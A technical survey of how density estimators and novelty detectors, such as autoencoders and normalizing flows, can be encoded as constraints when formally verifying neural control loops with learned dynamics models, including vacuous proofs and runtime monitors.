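# Density estimators and novelty detectors as constraints in the verification of neural closed loops

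## Neural closed loops, verification queries and detectors

In a neural closed loop, one neural network, the controller, chooses the control input, and another, the dynamics model, predicts how the controlled machine (the plant) responds. Engineers fit the dynamics model to recorded transitions, usually because nobody has good enough equations for the plant. Formally verifying the loop means proving that, from every starting state in a given set, the system stays out of an unsafe region for a given number of steps. The proof is about the dynamics model rather than the plant, and the model can be trusted only near its training data. One proposal is to add a detector, a trained function that scores how much an input differs from the training data, and to check only the states that the detector accepts.

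### From a loop to a single query

Write x(t) for the state of the plant at step t, u(t) for the control input, f for the dynamics model and c for the controller. The loop is then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = c(x(t)).

The running example is a motorised cart on a straight track. Its state consists of its position p and velocity v, and the control input u is the force of the motor. The controller computes u from p and v, and the dynamics model f computes the next position and velocity from p, v and u. A detector that checks whether an input to f resembles its training data therefore also takes p, v and u as input. The track ends at p = 1, and the property to prove is that a cart starting near p = 0 at low speed never passes p = 1 within ten steps.

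*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) uses the name "neural feedback loop" for any system of this kind, whether the controller, the dynamics or both are networks. In most of the literature, only the controller is a network. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) notes that such work typically assumes perfect knowledge of the dynamics. *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues) treats the case where both the controller and the dynamics are ReLU networks, and its construction is the relevant one here.

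The verifier unrolls the loop. It introduces variables for x(0), attaches a copy of c to compute u(0), attaches a copy of f to compute x(1), and repeats this to the end of the horizon, the number of steps that the proof covers. The copies share their weights, but each has its own variables because a neuron takes a different value at every step. Finally, the verifier adds the negation of the safety property, which is that p is greater than 1 at some step. Together these constraints form the verification query. If a solver finds values that satisfy all of them, those values are a counterexample, a complete trajectory that ends in the barrier. If it shows that no such values exist, the property holds for the model. With 40 hidden neurons in f and 20 in c, the ten-step query for the cart contains 600 neurons.

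Dutta and colleagues ran this on seven benchmark loops with two to four state variables. The smallest took 7.53 seconds. A three-variable loop checked one step at a time took 48 seconds, while another of similar size, with five steps merged into each query, took over an hour. The comparison is only suggestive because the systems differ, but it fits the expectation that merging steps slows verification. The team trained the plant networks on data simulated from known differential equations, but their proofs apply to the networks, not the equations.

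### What a solver does with a ReLU

Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, in most verified networks the ReLU, y = max(z, 0). The weighted sum is already a linear equation. The maximum is not, but Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give an exact replacement for it. Suppose z is known to lie between a lower bound L, which is negative, and an upper bound U, which is positive. Add a variable a that may only be 0 or 1, and require

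y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z, and the first then forces z to be at least 0. When a = 0, the first and third force y to equal 0, and z can't be positive. So the four inequalities and the binary variable describe the ReLU exactly. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses the same encoding for closed loops. A query made of linear constraints and binary variables is a mixed-integer linear program, for which general-purpose solvers exist.

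A neuron needs a binary variable only if it is unstable, meaning that its input z can take either sign in the region under study, so the solver has to consider two cases. If the bounds show that z is never negative, then y = z; if z is never positive, then y = 0. Solve time therefore depends heavily on the quality of the bounds L and U. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for a handwritten-digit classifier without using the fact that the input was confined to a small region, the mean solve time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds. Good bounds are harder to obtain in a closed loop, because the range of x(5) depends on the ranges at all earlier steps. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, make this point about problems that span several time steps, where the bounds have to pass through the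 whole depth of the program.

A solver that works on the exact encoding is complete, meaning that given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a counterexample. But exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Everett (2021) notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, and solve times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size. In the experiments in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), computation time grew exponentially with the number of hidden layers and of neurons per layer.

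Bound propagation takes less computation than tracking which side of zero each neuron falls on. It pushes a range of values through the network layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. For a neuron with L = −2 and U = 3, the tightest straight line that stays above the ReLU over that range passes through 1.2 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. The computed range can therefore include outputs that the network can never produce. A proof is still sound, because the range contains all the true outputs. But if the range touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the bounds may just be loose.

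As Everett explains, overestimates compound over time in a closed loop because the network's outputs feed its next inputs. Suppose the next position is p + u and the controller outputs u = −p, so that the true next position is always 0. If p starts between 0 and 1, a method that keeps only the separate ranges of p and u puts the next position between −1 and 1 and the one after that between −2 and 2. After ten steps, its interval is 1,024 units wide. Tracking how p and u depend on each other prevents this growth, which is why unrolling the loop helps even an approximate method. Chaudhury and colleagues distinguish between repeating a one-step analysis T times and analysing one graph that holds T copies of the loop. They use the repeated analysis and train the controller so that its bounds stay tight. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) moves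 partway towards the single graph by merging several control periods into one large network, with the dynamics appended as a layer.

The strongest current tools mix the two approaches. They propagate bounds, and where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem by halving a range of states or fixing the sign of an unstable neuron, then propagate again. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) brings this branch-and-bound scheme to closed loops and tests it on 12 benchmark instances. The specification holds in eight of them, and the tool certified six of those. On a unicycle model over 50 steps, it took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 and 16,348 for two mixed-integer tools and 13 for CORA, an older propagation tool. None of the six tools tested could settle a 12-variable quadrotor instance. All of the plants are equations rather than learned networks, and no query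 contains a detector, so the results show how the tools perform without the extra computation these would add.

### Where a learned model goes wrong

Training adjusts f until its predictions match the recorded transitions, but it does not determine what f predicts elsewhere. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its predictions beyond the data follow whichever linear pieces it has there. If the cart's log contains no velocity above 1, the network still returns a next state at v = 3, and the query uses that state as if it were correct.

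This can produce either a false violation or a false proof of safety. The solver may return a violating trajectory in which the cart lurches forward at v = 3, which no real cart would do. Or f may predict that the motor stops the cart from v = 3 as easily as from v = 1, and the solver then proves safety from a false premise. The false proof is arguably more dangerous, because an engineer can check a suspicious trajectory on the real system or a simulator, but a false proof provides no trajectory to check.

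The best measurements of how readily a search ends up in such places come from planning, where an optimizer searches a dynamics model for good action sequences rather than for violations. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared the distance to the goal predicted by the model with the distance reached in a simulator, on 50 unseen trajectories in a maze task. Gradient-based planning kept reducing the predicted distance without a matching reduction in the simulated one. The paper hypothesizes that gradient steps drive the model into states outside its training data, where errors accumulate from step to step. A planner that samples many candidate sequences and keeps the best showed almost no gap between the two distances.

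*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), however, found that every planner was overoptimistic by nearly the same amount at a ten-step horizon, and found no evidence that its combined gradient-and-sampling planner exploited the model more than sampling alone. Sampling planners can also exploit model errors. The robot planner in *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates near the existing policy's actions because implausible actions yield exploitable prediction errors. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that any optimizer concentrates on sequences where the model's error happens to be favourable, but adds that not every optimized plan leaves the data.

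A solver for a closed loop has less freedom than these planners. The controller fixes every action, so the solver chooses only the starting state, plus disturbances if the query allows any. If every trajectory from the starting set stays within familiar states, the solver has no unfamiliar ones to exploit. But a complete solver doesn't sample, so the comparative robustness of sampling planners gives little reason to expect the same here. If even one starting state in the set leads to a region where f wrongly predicts a crash, the solver will find it.

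### Three kinds of detector

The obvious repair is to restrict the solver to inputs that resemble f's training data. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that counterexamples to properties meant to hold for all inputs are often unlike any real data and hence of little value. They add a network trained on the data to the query, so that the property has to hold only for inputs similar to that data. They did this for image classifiers, one input at a time. In a closed loop, a detector would check (p, v, u) at each step, and the proof would cover only trajectories that the detector accepts at every step. Three families of detector are candidates.

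An autoencoder is a network trained to copy its input through a narrow middle layer. For the cart, it might compress three numbers into two and expand them back to three. The score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and its copy, because the network is expected to copy well only inputs that resemble its training data. The detector accepts inputs that score at or below a threshold, which is usually chosen to give a tolerable rate of false alarms, as *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) describes for radar. With 10,000 recorded triples and a tolerance of 1%, one sets the threshold so that 100 of them score above it.

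Density estimators learn how probable each point is. The main neural version is the normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the distribution of the data. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded points. Because the network is invertible, a change of variables gives the exact likelihood of any new triple, and the score is the negative logarithm of that likelihood. The accepted set is a density level set, the region where the estimated density exceeds a chosen value. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) shows how to derive that value from the same kind of false-alarm level. However, *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, warns that flows can assign higher likelihoods to data unlike their training data than to the training data itself.

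A one-class classifier learns a boundary directly, without estimating a density. In the simplest version, training looks for the smallest ball that encloses the recorded triples, with a parameter that caps the fraction allowed to fall outside. The score is the distance from the centre and the threshold is the radius, so training can set the threshold. Since a ball rarely fits real data, deep versions first pass the points through a network and draw the ball around its outputs. Unless training guards against it, the network can satisfy its objective by sending every input to the centre, which produces a detector that accepts everything. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* discusses this risk.

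In all three families, the threshold usually comes from normal data alone. This controls false rejections, the familiar points that the detector rejects, at least for future data that resemble the log. It does not control false acceptances, the unfamiliar points that the detector accepts, which let the solver return to places where f is wrong.

No published study appears to have encoded a detector at every step of a closed-loop proof. Adding an autoencoder with 30 hidden ReLUs at each step would increase the cart's ten-step query from 600 neurons to 900. How much does a detector slow the solver, and can anyone trust it to identify where the dynamics model is accurate?

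## What a proof says when it covers only accepted states

Adding a detector to the verification query makes the statement that the solver proves conditional:

For every starting state and every step k up to the horizon, if the detector accepts (x(t), u(t)) at every step t before k, then x(k) is safe.

A violation is now a starting state and a step k such that the detector's score stays at or below the threshold from step 0 to step k − 1, and x(k) lies in the unsafe region. The condition stops at k − 1 because the dynamics model computes x(k) from x(k − 1) and u(k − 1), so whether the prediction can be trusted depends on that pair. Requiring the detector to accept x(k) as well could exclude every crash from the query. If the cart never hit the barrier during recording, the log contains no position beyond 1, and a good detector rejects all such positions. The solver would then find no accepted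 crash, no matter how bad the controller is.

### After the first rejection

The proof covers a trajectory only up to the first state that the detector rejects. A system with one state variable, x, shows how much this can leave out. The system follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t), starts with x between 0 and 0.9, and is unsafe when x is 1.25 or more. The factor 1.2 already includes the controller's effect, so the detector needs only x as input. It accepts states up to x = 1.

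Every accepted state leads to at most 1.2, which is below 1.25, so the proof succeeds for any horizon. But a start at 0.9 goes to 1.08 and then to 1.296, which is unsafe. The proof doesn't cover that second step because the detector rejects 1.08. The ten-step proof holds even though more than three quarters of the starting interval reaches the unsafe region within ten steps. Ten steps multiply the state by about 6.19, which is enough to make every start above 0.202 unsafe.

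With the threshold at 1.1, the detector accepts 1.08, and the solver returns 0.9, 1.08, 1.296 as a counterexample. Below a threshold of 1.25/1.2, or about 1.042, the solver finds no counterexample and the proof succeeds. The proof is the same whatever the real plant does above 1, but that behavior determines whether the lower threshold is a mistake. If the state keeps growing by a fifth at each step, the proof leaves out a real crash. If a spring buffer missing from the log slows it down there, the crash is an error of the model, and excluding it was correct.

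Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the general rule that a guarantee about a model carries over to the deployed system only if the assumptions linking the two hold. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Claims about the model's fidelity were the second most common type, but explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. A detector lets a computer check part of a fidelity assumption at every step. The other part is that f must be accurate wherever the detector accepts. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a model can be wrong even in regions that its training data cover.

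Small errors in f also matter, because the solver checks the model's trajectory, which can differ from the plant's, and the detector may accept one and reject the other. The query can allow for these errors by letting the next state be anything within a distance e of f's prediction. The solver then covers every real trajectory whose one-step errors stay within e, though the query can't establish that the plant's errors do. In the one-variable system, an accepted state now leads to at most 1.2 + e, so the proof still holds for any e below 0.05.

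### What each detector error does to the proof

If a detector wrongly rejects a real input, the proof does not cover the network's behaviour on that input. The closest worked-out case is in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (DATE 2020), which studies an Audi driving network that takes a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and orientation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left". Nobody can write down constraints that describe all images of a road bending right, so they trained a second network to recognize such images and added it to the verification query. They write γ for the probability that an image shows a right bend but the second network rejects it. The proof omits those images, so it supports the claim only with probability 1 − γ, and even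 that requires the driving network to behave safely on any training images that the second network wrongly rejects.

In a closed loop, omissions accumulate because each rejection removes the rest of the trajectory. If the detector wrongly rejects 1% of real points at each step, ten steps can lose up to 10% of real trajectories. The loss is 9.6% if the errors are independent and smaller if they tend to fall on the same trajectories. The lost trajectories are unlikely to be a random sample. A threshold that rejects the highest-scoring 1% of recorded triples rejects the most unusual ones, which for the cart might come from its fastest runs towards the barrier.

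If the detector falsely accepts a state, verification can again produce false violations and false proofs of safety. Suppose the detector in the one-variable system accepts states up to 1.04. The proof still succeeds, because 1.04 leads to 1.248. But if the real plant jumps from 1.02 to 1.3, it crashes even though the detector accepted every earlier state. The theorem is still true of the model, but it no longer applies to the plant.

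The encoding can introduce errors separate from the detector's, because a solver may have to work with an approximation of the accepted set. Let A be the set that the detector accepts and B the set in the query. If B contains A, every trajectory that stays in A also stays in B, so a proof for B covers A too. If B omits part of A, a trajectory can pass through the omitted part and crash without being covered by the proof. For example, if the detector's threshold is 1.1 and the query uses 1, the proof succeeds but misses the trajectory 0.9, 1.08, 1.296, because the query excludes 1.08.

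In the opposite case, where the detector's threshold is 1 and the query uses 1.1, the solver returns a false alarm. Running the detector on the counterexample reveals this, because the detector rejects 1.08. Overestimating the accepted set can therefore prevent a proof of the conditional claim about the model, but it can't produce a wrong one. This doesn't justify raising the deployed detector's threshold, which would let the plant enter states where f has less support.

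An assumption can also be derived by working backwards from the safety property. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to compute the weakest assumption under which a controller and its dynamics are safe, one that excludes no behaviour unnecessarily, and how to use it as a run-time monitor. For the one-variable system, the assumption would be that x stays below about 1.042. That limit comes from the safety property, not the data. If the log stops at 1, no data supports f between 1 and 1.042.

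### Vacuous proofs

Shrinking the accepted set makes a conditional proof easier, and eventually trivial. Suppose the detector was trained on velocities in metres per second, but the query uses kilometres per hour. The detector may then reject every starting state. In that case, no trajectory meets the condition after step 0, and the solver reports no violation.

Hardware engineers know this problem well. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, repeats the standard example, the rule that a grant eventually follows every request. A system in which nobody sends a request satisfies this rule vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a finding by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial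 model checkers now routinely test for vacuity.

The proof for step k is vacuous if the detector accepts no trajectory up to step k − 1. To check this, the solver searches for such a trajectory using the same query without the requirement that x(k) is unsafe. This is a case of a general test in *LASA*, which replaces one part of a property first with "true" and then with "false"; if the verdict is the same both times, that part had no effect. When "x(k) is safe" is replaced with "true", the property always holds, and when it is replaced with "false", the property holds only if the detector accepts no trajectory that far.

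Passing this test is weak evidence, though. In the one-variable system, a trajectory that starts at 0 stays there, so the solver can find an accepted trajectory of any length. But the detector accepts a trajectory at every step from 0 to 9 only if the trajectory starts at or below 0.194, so the claim about step ten covers only about 22% of the starting interval. A more informative check is to sample starting states, run the model, and report the share of trajectories that the detector still accepts at each step. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) ask for assumptions that contain many states for a similar reason in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. If a model is safe only under trivial assumptions, few real runs satisfy them, and a monitor would sound the alarm constantly.

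### Enforcing the condition in operation

Nobody knows whether the proof applies to a given run unless something checks the condition while the plant runs. Cheng and colleagues therefore based their proof on an assumption the car can check. They verified only the layers near the network's output, and for each neuron feeding those layers they recorded the smallest and largest values over the training images, for instance −0.1 and 0.6. The proof assumes that the values stay within these ranges, and a monitor raises a warning when one doesn't. Ranges for single neurons were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

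On this basis they proved, conditionally, that the network can't suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead. The ranges amount to a very simple detector made of linear inequalities. But the proof concerns one image at a time, so the problem of a rejection partway through a trajectory doesn't arise.

In a closed loop, the monitor would run the detector from the query, with the same threshold, on the plant's actual state and proposed control input before the motor applies that input. If the detector rejects the pair, a fallback controller takes over, so the acceptance condition holds while the neural controller is in charge. If the first rejection comes at step k, the proof shows that the fallback takes over in a safe state, x(k), provided that f is accurate enough on accepted pairs.

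A state can be safe even if no controller can recover from it. In the one-variable system, the handover can happen anywhere above 1 and up to 1.2. Suppose the fallback takes one step to have any effect, so the state grows by a factor of 1.2 once more. From 1.08, the plant reaches 1.296 and crashes. A proof must show that the fallback works from every possible handover state, and it can't use f as its model there because the detector rejects those states. It needs a separate model for the fallback or a physical argument, such as one based on a brake's measured stopping distance.

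In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) let a monitor admit an action only if the action keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback able to take over. They also require every command from the controller to the motor to pass through the monitor. The probability of a violation is then at most the probability that the monitor's set of permitted actions contains a bad one, summed over all steps, plus the probability that the design-time safety argument fails. With 0.001 per step over ten steps and 0.005 for the safety argument, the bound is 0.015. A detector doesn't supply these per-step probabilities, because it measures resemblance to the data, not whether the fallback can still recover.

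Retries also make wrong admissions more likely. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a controller can keep proposing actions until the monitor admits one, and errors are independent, a 5% chance of wrongly admitting each candidate becomes a 40% chance of at least one wrong admission after ten candidates and 92% after 50. The cart's controller proposes one input per state, so this problem doesn't arise unless retries are added. Adding them would also invalidate the proof, which assumes u(t) = c(x(t)).

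A monitor can instead switch before the system reaches a rejected state. The method in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks, at each observation, every state the system could reach within a chosen period, such as the time a vehicle needs to stop. If the check finishes before the next observation and finds no problem, the safety conditions hold for that whole period. But the method needs a guaranteed overestimate of where the system can go, which a learned dynamics model doesn't provide by itself. Without some such margin, a detector may raise the alarm too late to help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) addresses this danger by attaching a required response and a deadline to every monitored condition.

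When control returns to the neural controller, the proof covers this second run only if the plant has returned to the starting set, because the proof assumes that a run begins there.

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, avoids this question by continuing to reject any object it has rejected once. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its safety case. When the radar reports an object on a collision course and a neural network recognizes a pedestrian in the camera image, an autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image around the pedestrian. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and doesn't brake.

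The rule is meant to prevent braking for harmless shapes such as cones. On verification images of objects within 80 metres, the autoencoder cut false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. None of the three human figures in those images had appeared in training, yet one of them, a construction worker, accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. SMIRK still met its requirement to recognize at least 93% of pedestrians at that range. The team switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it couldn't reliably separate pedestrians from cylinders.

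SMIRK is supported by tests rather than a proof, and its autoencoder scores images rather than states and control inputs, but it shows that the harm from a false rejection depends on what the rejection triggers. Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe, which is reasonable if an alarm hands control to a competent backup. In SMIRK, a false alarm means the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

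Ruchkin and colleagues also measured how well monitored assumptions predict safety. They verified two systems with neural controllers, a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, and built two monitors for each. On the mountain car, one monitor detected almost perfectly whether its assumption held, with an AUROC of 0.987 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a predictor of safety, it scored only 0.699. Multiplying the two monitors' confidences raised that to 0.784. The dynamics in these proofs were equations rather than learned networks, but the same problem probably applies to detectors. A detector could recognize familiar inputs very well and still predict crashes only moderately well, because acceptance is only one of the assumptions behind the proof.

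Even if the monitor uses the same detector as the proof, it may not check the condition in the proof. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that the software library between a program and its environment can change the format of the data. They added a second verification step to ensure that alarms correspond to real violations of the assumption. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) is a research agenda that proposes deriving monitors from the verification obligations, and it raises a similar concern about how physical states become observable to a monitor.

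Sensor noise has the same effect, because the monitor scores the measured state rather than the true one. Deliberately overestimating the accepted set can account for some of this noise. If the monitor in the one-variable system rejects measurements above 1 and the sensor is off by at most 0.04, the true state at an accepted step is at most 1.04. The proof still succeeds with the threshold at 1.04, so it covers the sensor error.

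None of this checks the learned model f itself. Mitsch and Platzer, in *ModelPlex*, start from the fact that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the real system once that system stops fitting the model. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) encountered such a mismatch in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They based their proofs on the specification of a highway driving task, but the simulator supplied for training the controllers did not match it. A second monitor could compare each state that f predicts with the state the plant reaches. It would catch some false acceptances, but only after the plant had taken the step.

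## How each detector is written as constraints

To limit a proof to accepted states, the verifier adds the constraint s(w) ≤ τ to the query for each time step, where w = (x(t), u(t)) is the detector's input, s(w) is its score, and τ is the threshold. For the cart, w is the triple (p, v, u). If the detector is a ReLU network, the encoding used for f and c can already compute the score. Depending on how the detector defines its score, comparing it with τ may need only a few linear inequalities or may need exponentials that no linear solver accepts.

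The published encodings come from work that treats one input or one decision at a time. This work covers image classifiers, test functions for optimizers and, in one case, a single control step for a sulfur recovery unit. In a closed loop, the verifier repeats the same formulas at every step.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses w into a code, and a decoder D, which expands the code. The query must include both, because the score compares w with its copy r = D(E(w)).

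Suppose the score is the largest error in any component, known as the maximum norm. For the cart, acceptance then means

−τ ≤ p − r₁ ≤ τ, −τ ≤ v − r₂ ≤ τ, −τ ≤ u − r₃ ≤ τ.

These are six linear inequalities, with no binary variables beyond those of the ReLUs. If the score is the sum of the absolute errors (the sum norm), it might seem that the solver has to consider the sign of each error separately. It doesn't. Add three variables e₁, e₂ and e₃, and require

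eᵢ ≥ wᵢ − rᵢ, eᵢ ≥ rᵢ − wᵢ, e₁ + e₂ + e₃ ≤ τ.

The first two inequalities make eᵢ at least as large as the absolute error. The solver may choose a larger value, but that only makes the last inequality harder to satisfy. So the inequalities can all be satisfied exactly when the absolute errors add up to at most τ.

In practice the score is often the squared error, (p − r₁)² + (v − r₂)² + (u − r₃)². Requiring this to be at most τ is a convex quadratic constraint, because the permitted errors fill a ball and the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi accept such constraints. A solver restricted to linear constraints can use a larger set instead. Every error in the ball has components with absolute values of at most √τ, and these absolute values add up to at most √(3τ). Imposing both conditions gives a polyhedron that contains the ball and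 has about 1.28 times its volume. The query then overestimates the accepted set, so the proof remains sound.

Requiring the detector to reject w is harder. With the maximum norm, at least one of six inequalities such as p − r₁ > τ must hold, so the encoding needs a binary variable for each inequality and a constraint that at least one of these variables equals 1. With the sum norm, there are eight combinations of signs to consider. With the squared error, the permitted errors lie outside a ball, and that region is not convex. Solvers work with non-strict inequalities, so each strict inequality also needs a small margin.

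The ordinary safety query needs only the constraints for acceptance. The constraints for rejection are needed when an engineer wants to prove that the detector accepts every starting state, because the solver then searches for a state that the detector rejects. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) poses a problem of this form, which is to determine whether a decoder still reproduces an image to within a squared error of τ when the code moves anywhere in a small box. A counterexample is a code whose error exceeds τ.

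Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, writes a ReLU autoencoder as a piecewise affine function, r = Γw + B, where the matrix Γ and vector B are fixed as long as no ReLU changes sign. With the maximum or sum norm, the accepted set is therefore a finite collection of flat-sided pieces, but those pieces need not lie near the data. Zhou gives the example of an all-zero image, which an autoencoder without bias terms reproduces perfectly even if the training images look nothing like it.

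Suppose every entry in the cart's log has the force u = −p. An autoencoder can then compress (p, v, u) into the two numbers (p − u)/2 and v, and expand a code (a, b) into (a, b, −a). Its largest error in any coordinate is |p + u|/2, which is zero throughout the log. The error is also zero at p = 100 and u = −100, so the detector accepts a cart a hundred track lengths away.

According to Zhou, reconstruction error is a valid measure of unfamiliarity only when the code lies among the codes of the training data. Zhou enforces this during training by passing the code through a softmax function, which isn't piecewise linear. A cruder constraint would be enough for a verification query. It would require each code variable to stay within the range recorded for it over the log. For the cart's two-number code, that adds four linear inequalities.

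### Normalizing flows

Write T for a normalizing flow run from the data towards its simple distribution, the base distribution, whose density is p_B. It maps w to a latent point h = T(w) with the same number of components, and the density of w follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p(w) = p_B(T(w)) · |det J(w)|.

J(w) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T at w, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T stretches volume near w. If T doubles the volume of a small region, the data density there is twice the latent density at the corresponding points. To check whether p(w) exceeds a chosen value, a solver therefore needs both T and the determinant.

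For an arbitrary network, the determinant is a complicated function of w. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, avoid the problem with a layer called additive coupling. It splits w into two parts and leaves the first unchanged:

h_a = w_a, h_b = w_b + m(w_a).

Here m can be any network. For the cart, w_a might be (p, v) and w_b might be u, so the layer outputs p, v and u + m(p, v). Its matrix of derivatives has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (∂m/∂p, ∂m/∂v, 1). The entries above the diagonal are zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, which is 1 for any m. The layer is also easy to invert, even if m has no inverse, because w_b = h_b − m(h_a).

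If m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise linear. The solver needs the usual encoding of m and one linear equation for each component of h_b. The inventors chose additive coupling partly for this piecewise linearity, which they wanted for numerical stability during training, not for verification.

A single layer changes only u, so the next layer has to swap the roles of the two parts. At least three layers are needed for every component to influence every other, and *NICE* generally uses four. A final layer multiplies each component by a learned constant, which lets the flow stretch or shrink space. The determinant is then the product of those constants, which still doesn't depend on w.

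Later flows usually rely on affine coupling, which Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Density estimation using Real NVP*:

h_b = w_b · exp(k(w_a)) + m(w_a),

where k is a second network. The determinant is the exponential of the sum of k's outputs, so it varies with w_a. This makes the flow more flexible, because it can stretch some regions more than others.

It also takes the query out of linear arithmetic, because h_b contains an exponential multiplied by w_b, which is itself a variable. The determinant is less of an obstacle, since its logarithm is the sum of k's outputs, which a ReLU network could supply. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, note that formulas with nonlinear terms may require slower solvers such as dReal. Bound propagation doesn't depend on piecewise linearity in the same way, but it doesn't give exact answers either.

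### From a density level set to linear constraints

VeriFlow is a flow designed for use inside verification queries. Its main theoretical result concerns flows whose determinant has the same absolute value κ everywhere. It also assumes that the base density depends only on the norm of h and falls as the norm grows, so that p_B(h) = g(‖h‖) for a decreasing function g. Under these conditions, every density level set consists of the points whose latent norm is below some radius r. The proof takes three steps:

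p(w) > t
⇔ g(‖T(w)‖) · κ > t
⇔ g(‖T(w)‖) > t/κ
⇔ ‖T(w)‖ < r,

where r is the norm at which g falls to t/κ. The first step is the change-of-variables formula, the second divides by a constant, and the third uses the fact that g is decreasing. (The paper defines its flow from latent points to data but writes this proof in the opposite direction. Since the flow is invertible, the result holds either way.)

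If the determinant varied with w, the bound t/κ would vary too, and no single radius would work. For example, in a flow with one variable, let T(w) = w for w < 1 and T(w) = 1 + 4(w − 1) for w ≥ 1, with the base density ½·exp(−|h|). At w = 0, the density is 0.5. Just above w = 1, it is 4 · ½ · exp(−1), or about 0.74, even though the latent point is farther from zero. A detector that accepted only latent points within 0.9 of zero would reject the points with the highest density.

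With a constant determinant, the choice of base distribution decides what kind of constraint the solver receives. The density of a standard Gaussian depends on the Euclidean norm, so the accepted latent points fill a ball and the constraint is quadratic, as with squared reconstruction error. Abu Zaid and colleagues favour distributions based on the sum norm, in particular the Laplace distribution. For three components its density is

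p_B(h) = ⅛ · exp(−|h₁| − |h₂| − |h₃|).

Acceptance then means that |h₁| + |h₂| + |h₃| is at most r, which takes the same seven linear inequalities as the autoencoder's sum norm. The level set contains a fraction q of the learned distribution when r is the q-quantile of the norm. For the three-component Laplace distribution and q = 0.99, r is 8.41. A base distribution built on the maximum norm needs only six inequalities, −r ≤ hᵢ ≤ r for each component.

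The textbook change-of-variables formula assumes a smooth map, but a ReLU flow has kinks. Abu Zaid and colleagues show that the formula still holds piece by piece. They split the data by affine region, apply the formula within each region and add up the results.

Additive coupling layers keep the determinant constant, and so does any invertible affine map, because its derivatives are constants. Each VeriFlow block applies an affine map, then an additive coupling layer, then the inverse of the affine map. The affine map mixes the components before coupling, so the flow can learn which combinations to relate instead of relying on a fixed split such as (p, v) and u. The determinants of the affine map and its inverse cancel within each block, and one last affine map sets the overall value of κ. In a query, the affine maps add only linear equations.

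Some invertible networks are piecewise linear but do not have a constant determinant. In LUNet, which uses leaky ReLUs (with a small slope below zero instead of a flat part), the determinant differs between affine regions. With a Laplace base distribution, the logarithm of the density is still piecewise linear, so a solver could encode it. But the solver would have to track the determinant in each region, and the level sets would no longer be simple shapes in latent space.

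In the AAAI-26 version of the paper, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner let the flow learn how its latent norms are distributed. If g does not decrease everywhere, a level set can be a shell, such as all points with a norm between 2 and 5. The lower limit on the norm is a rejection constraint and needs case splits.

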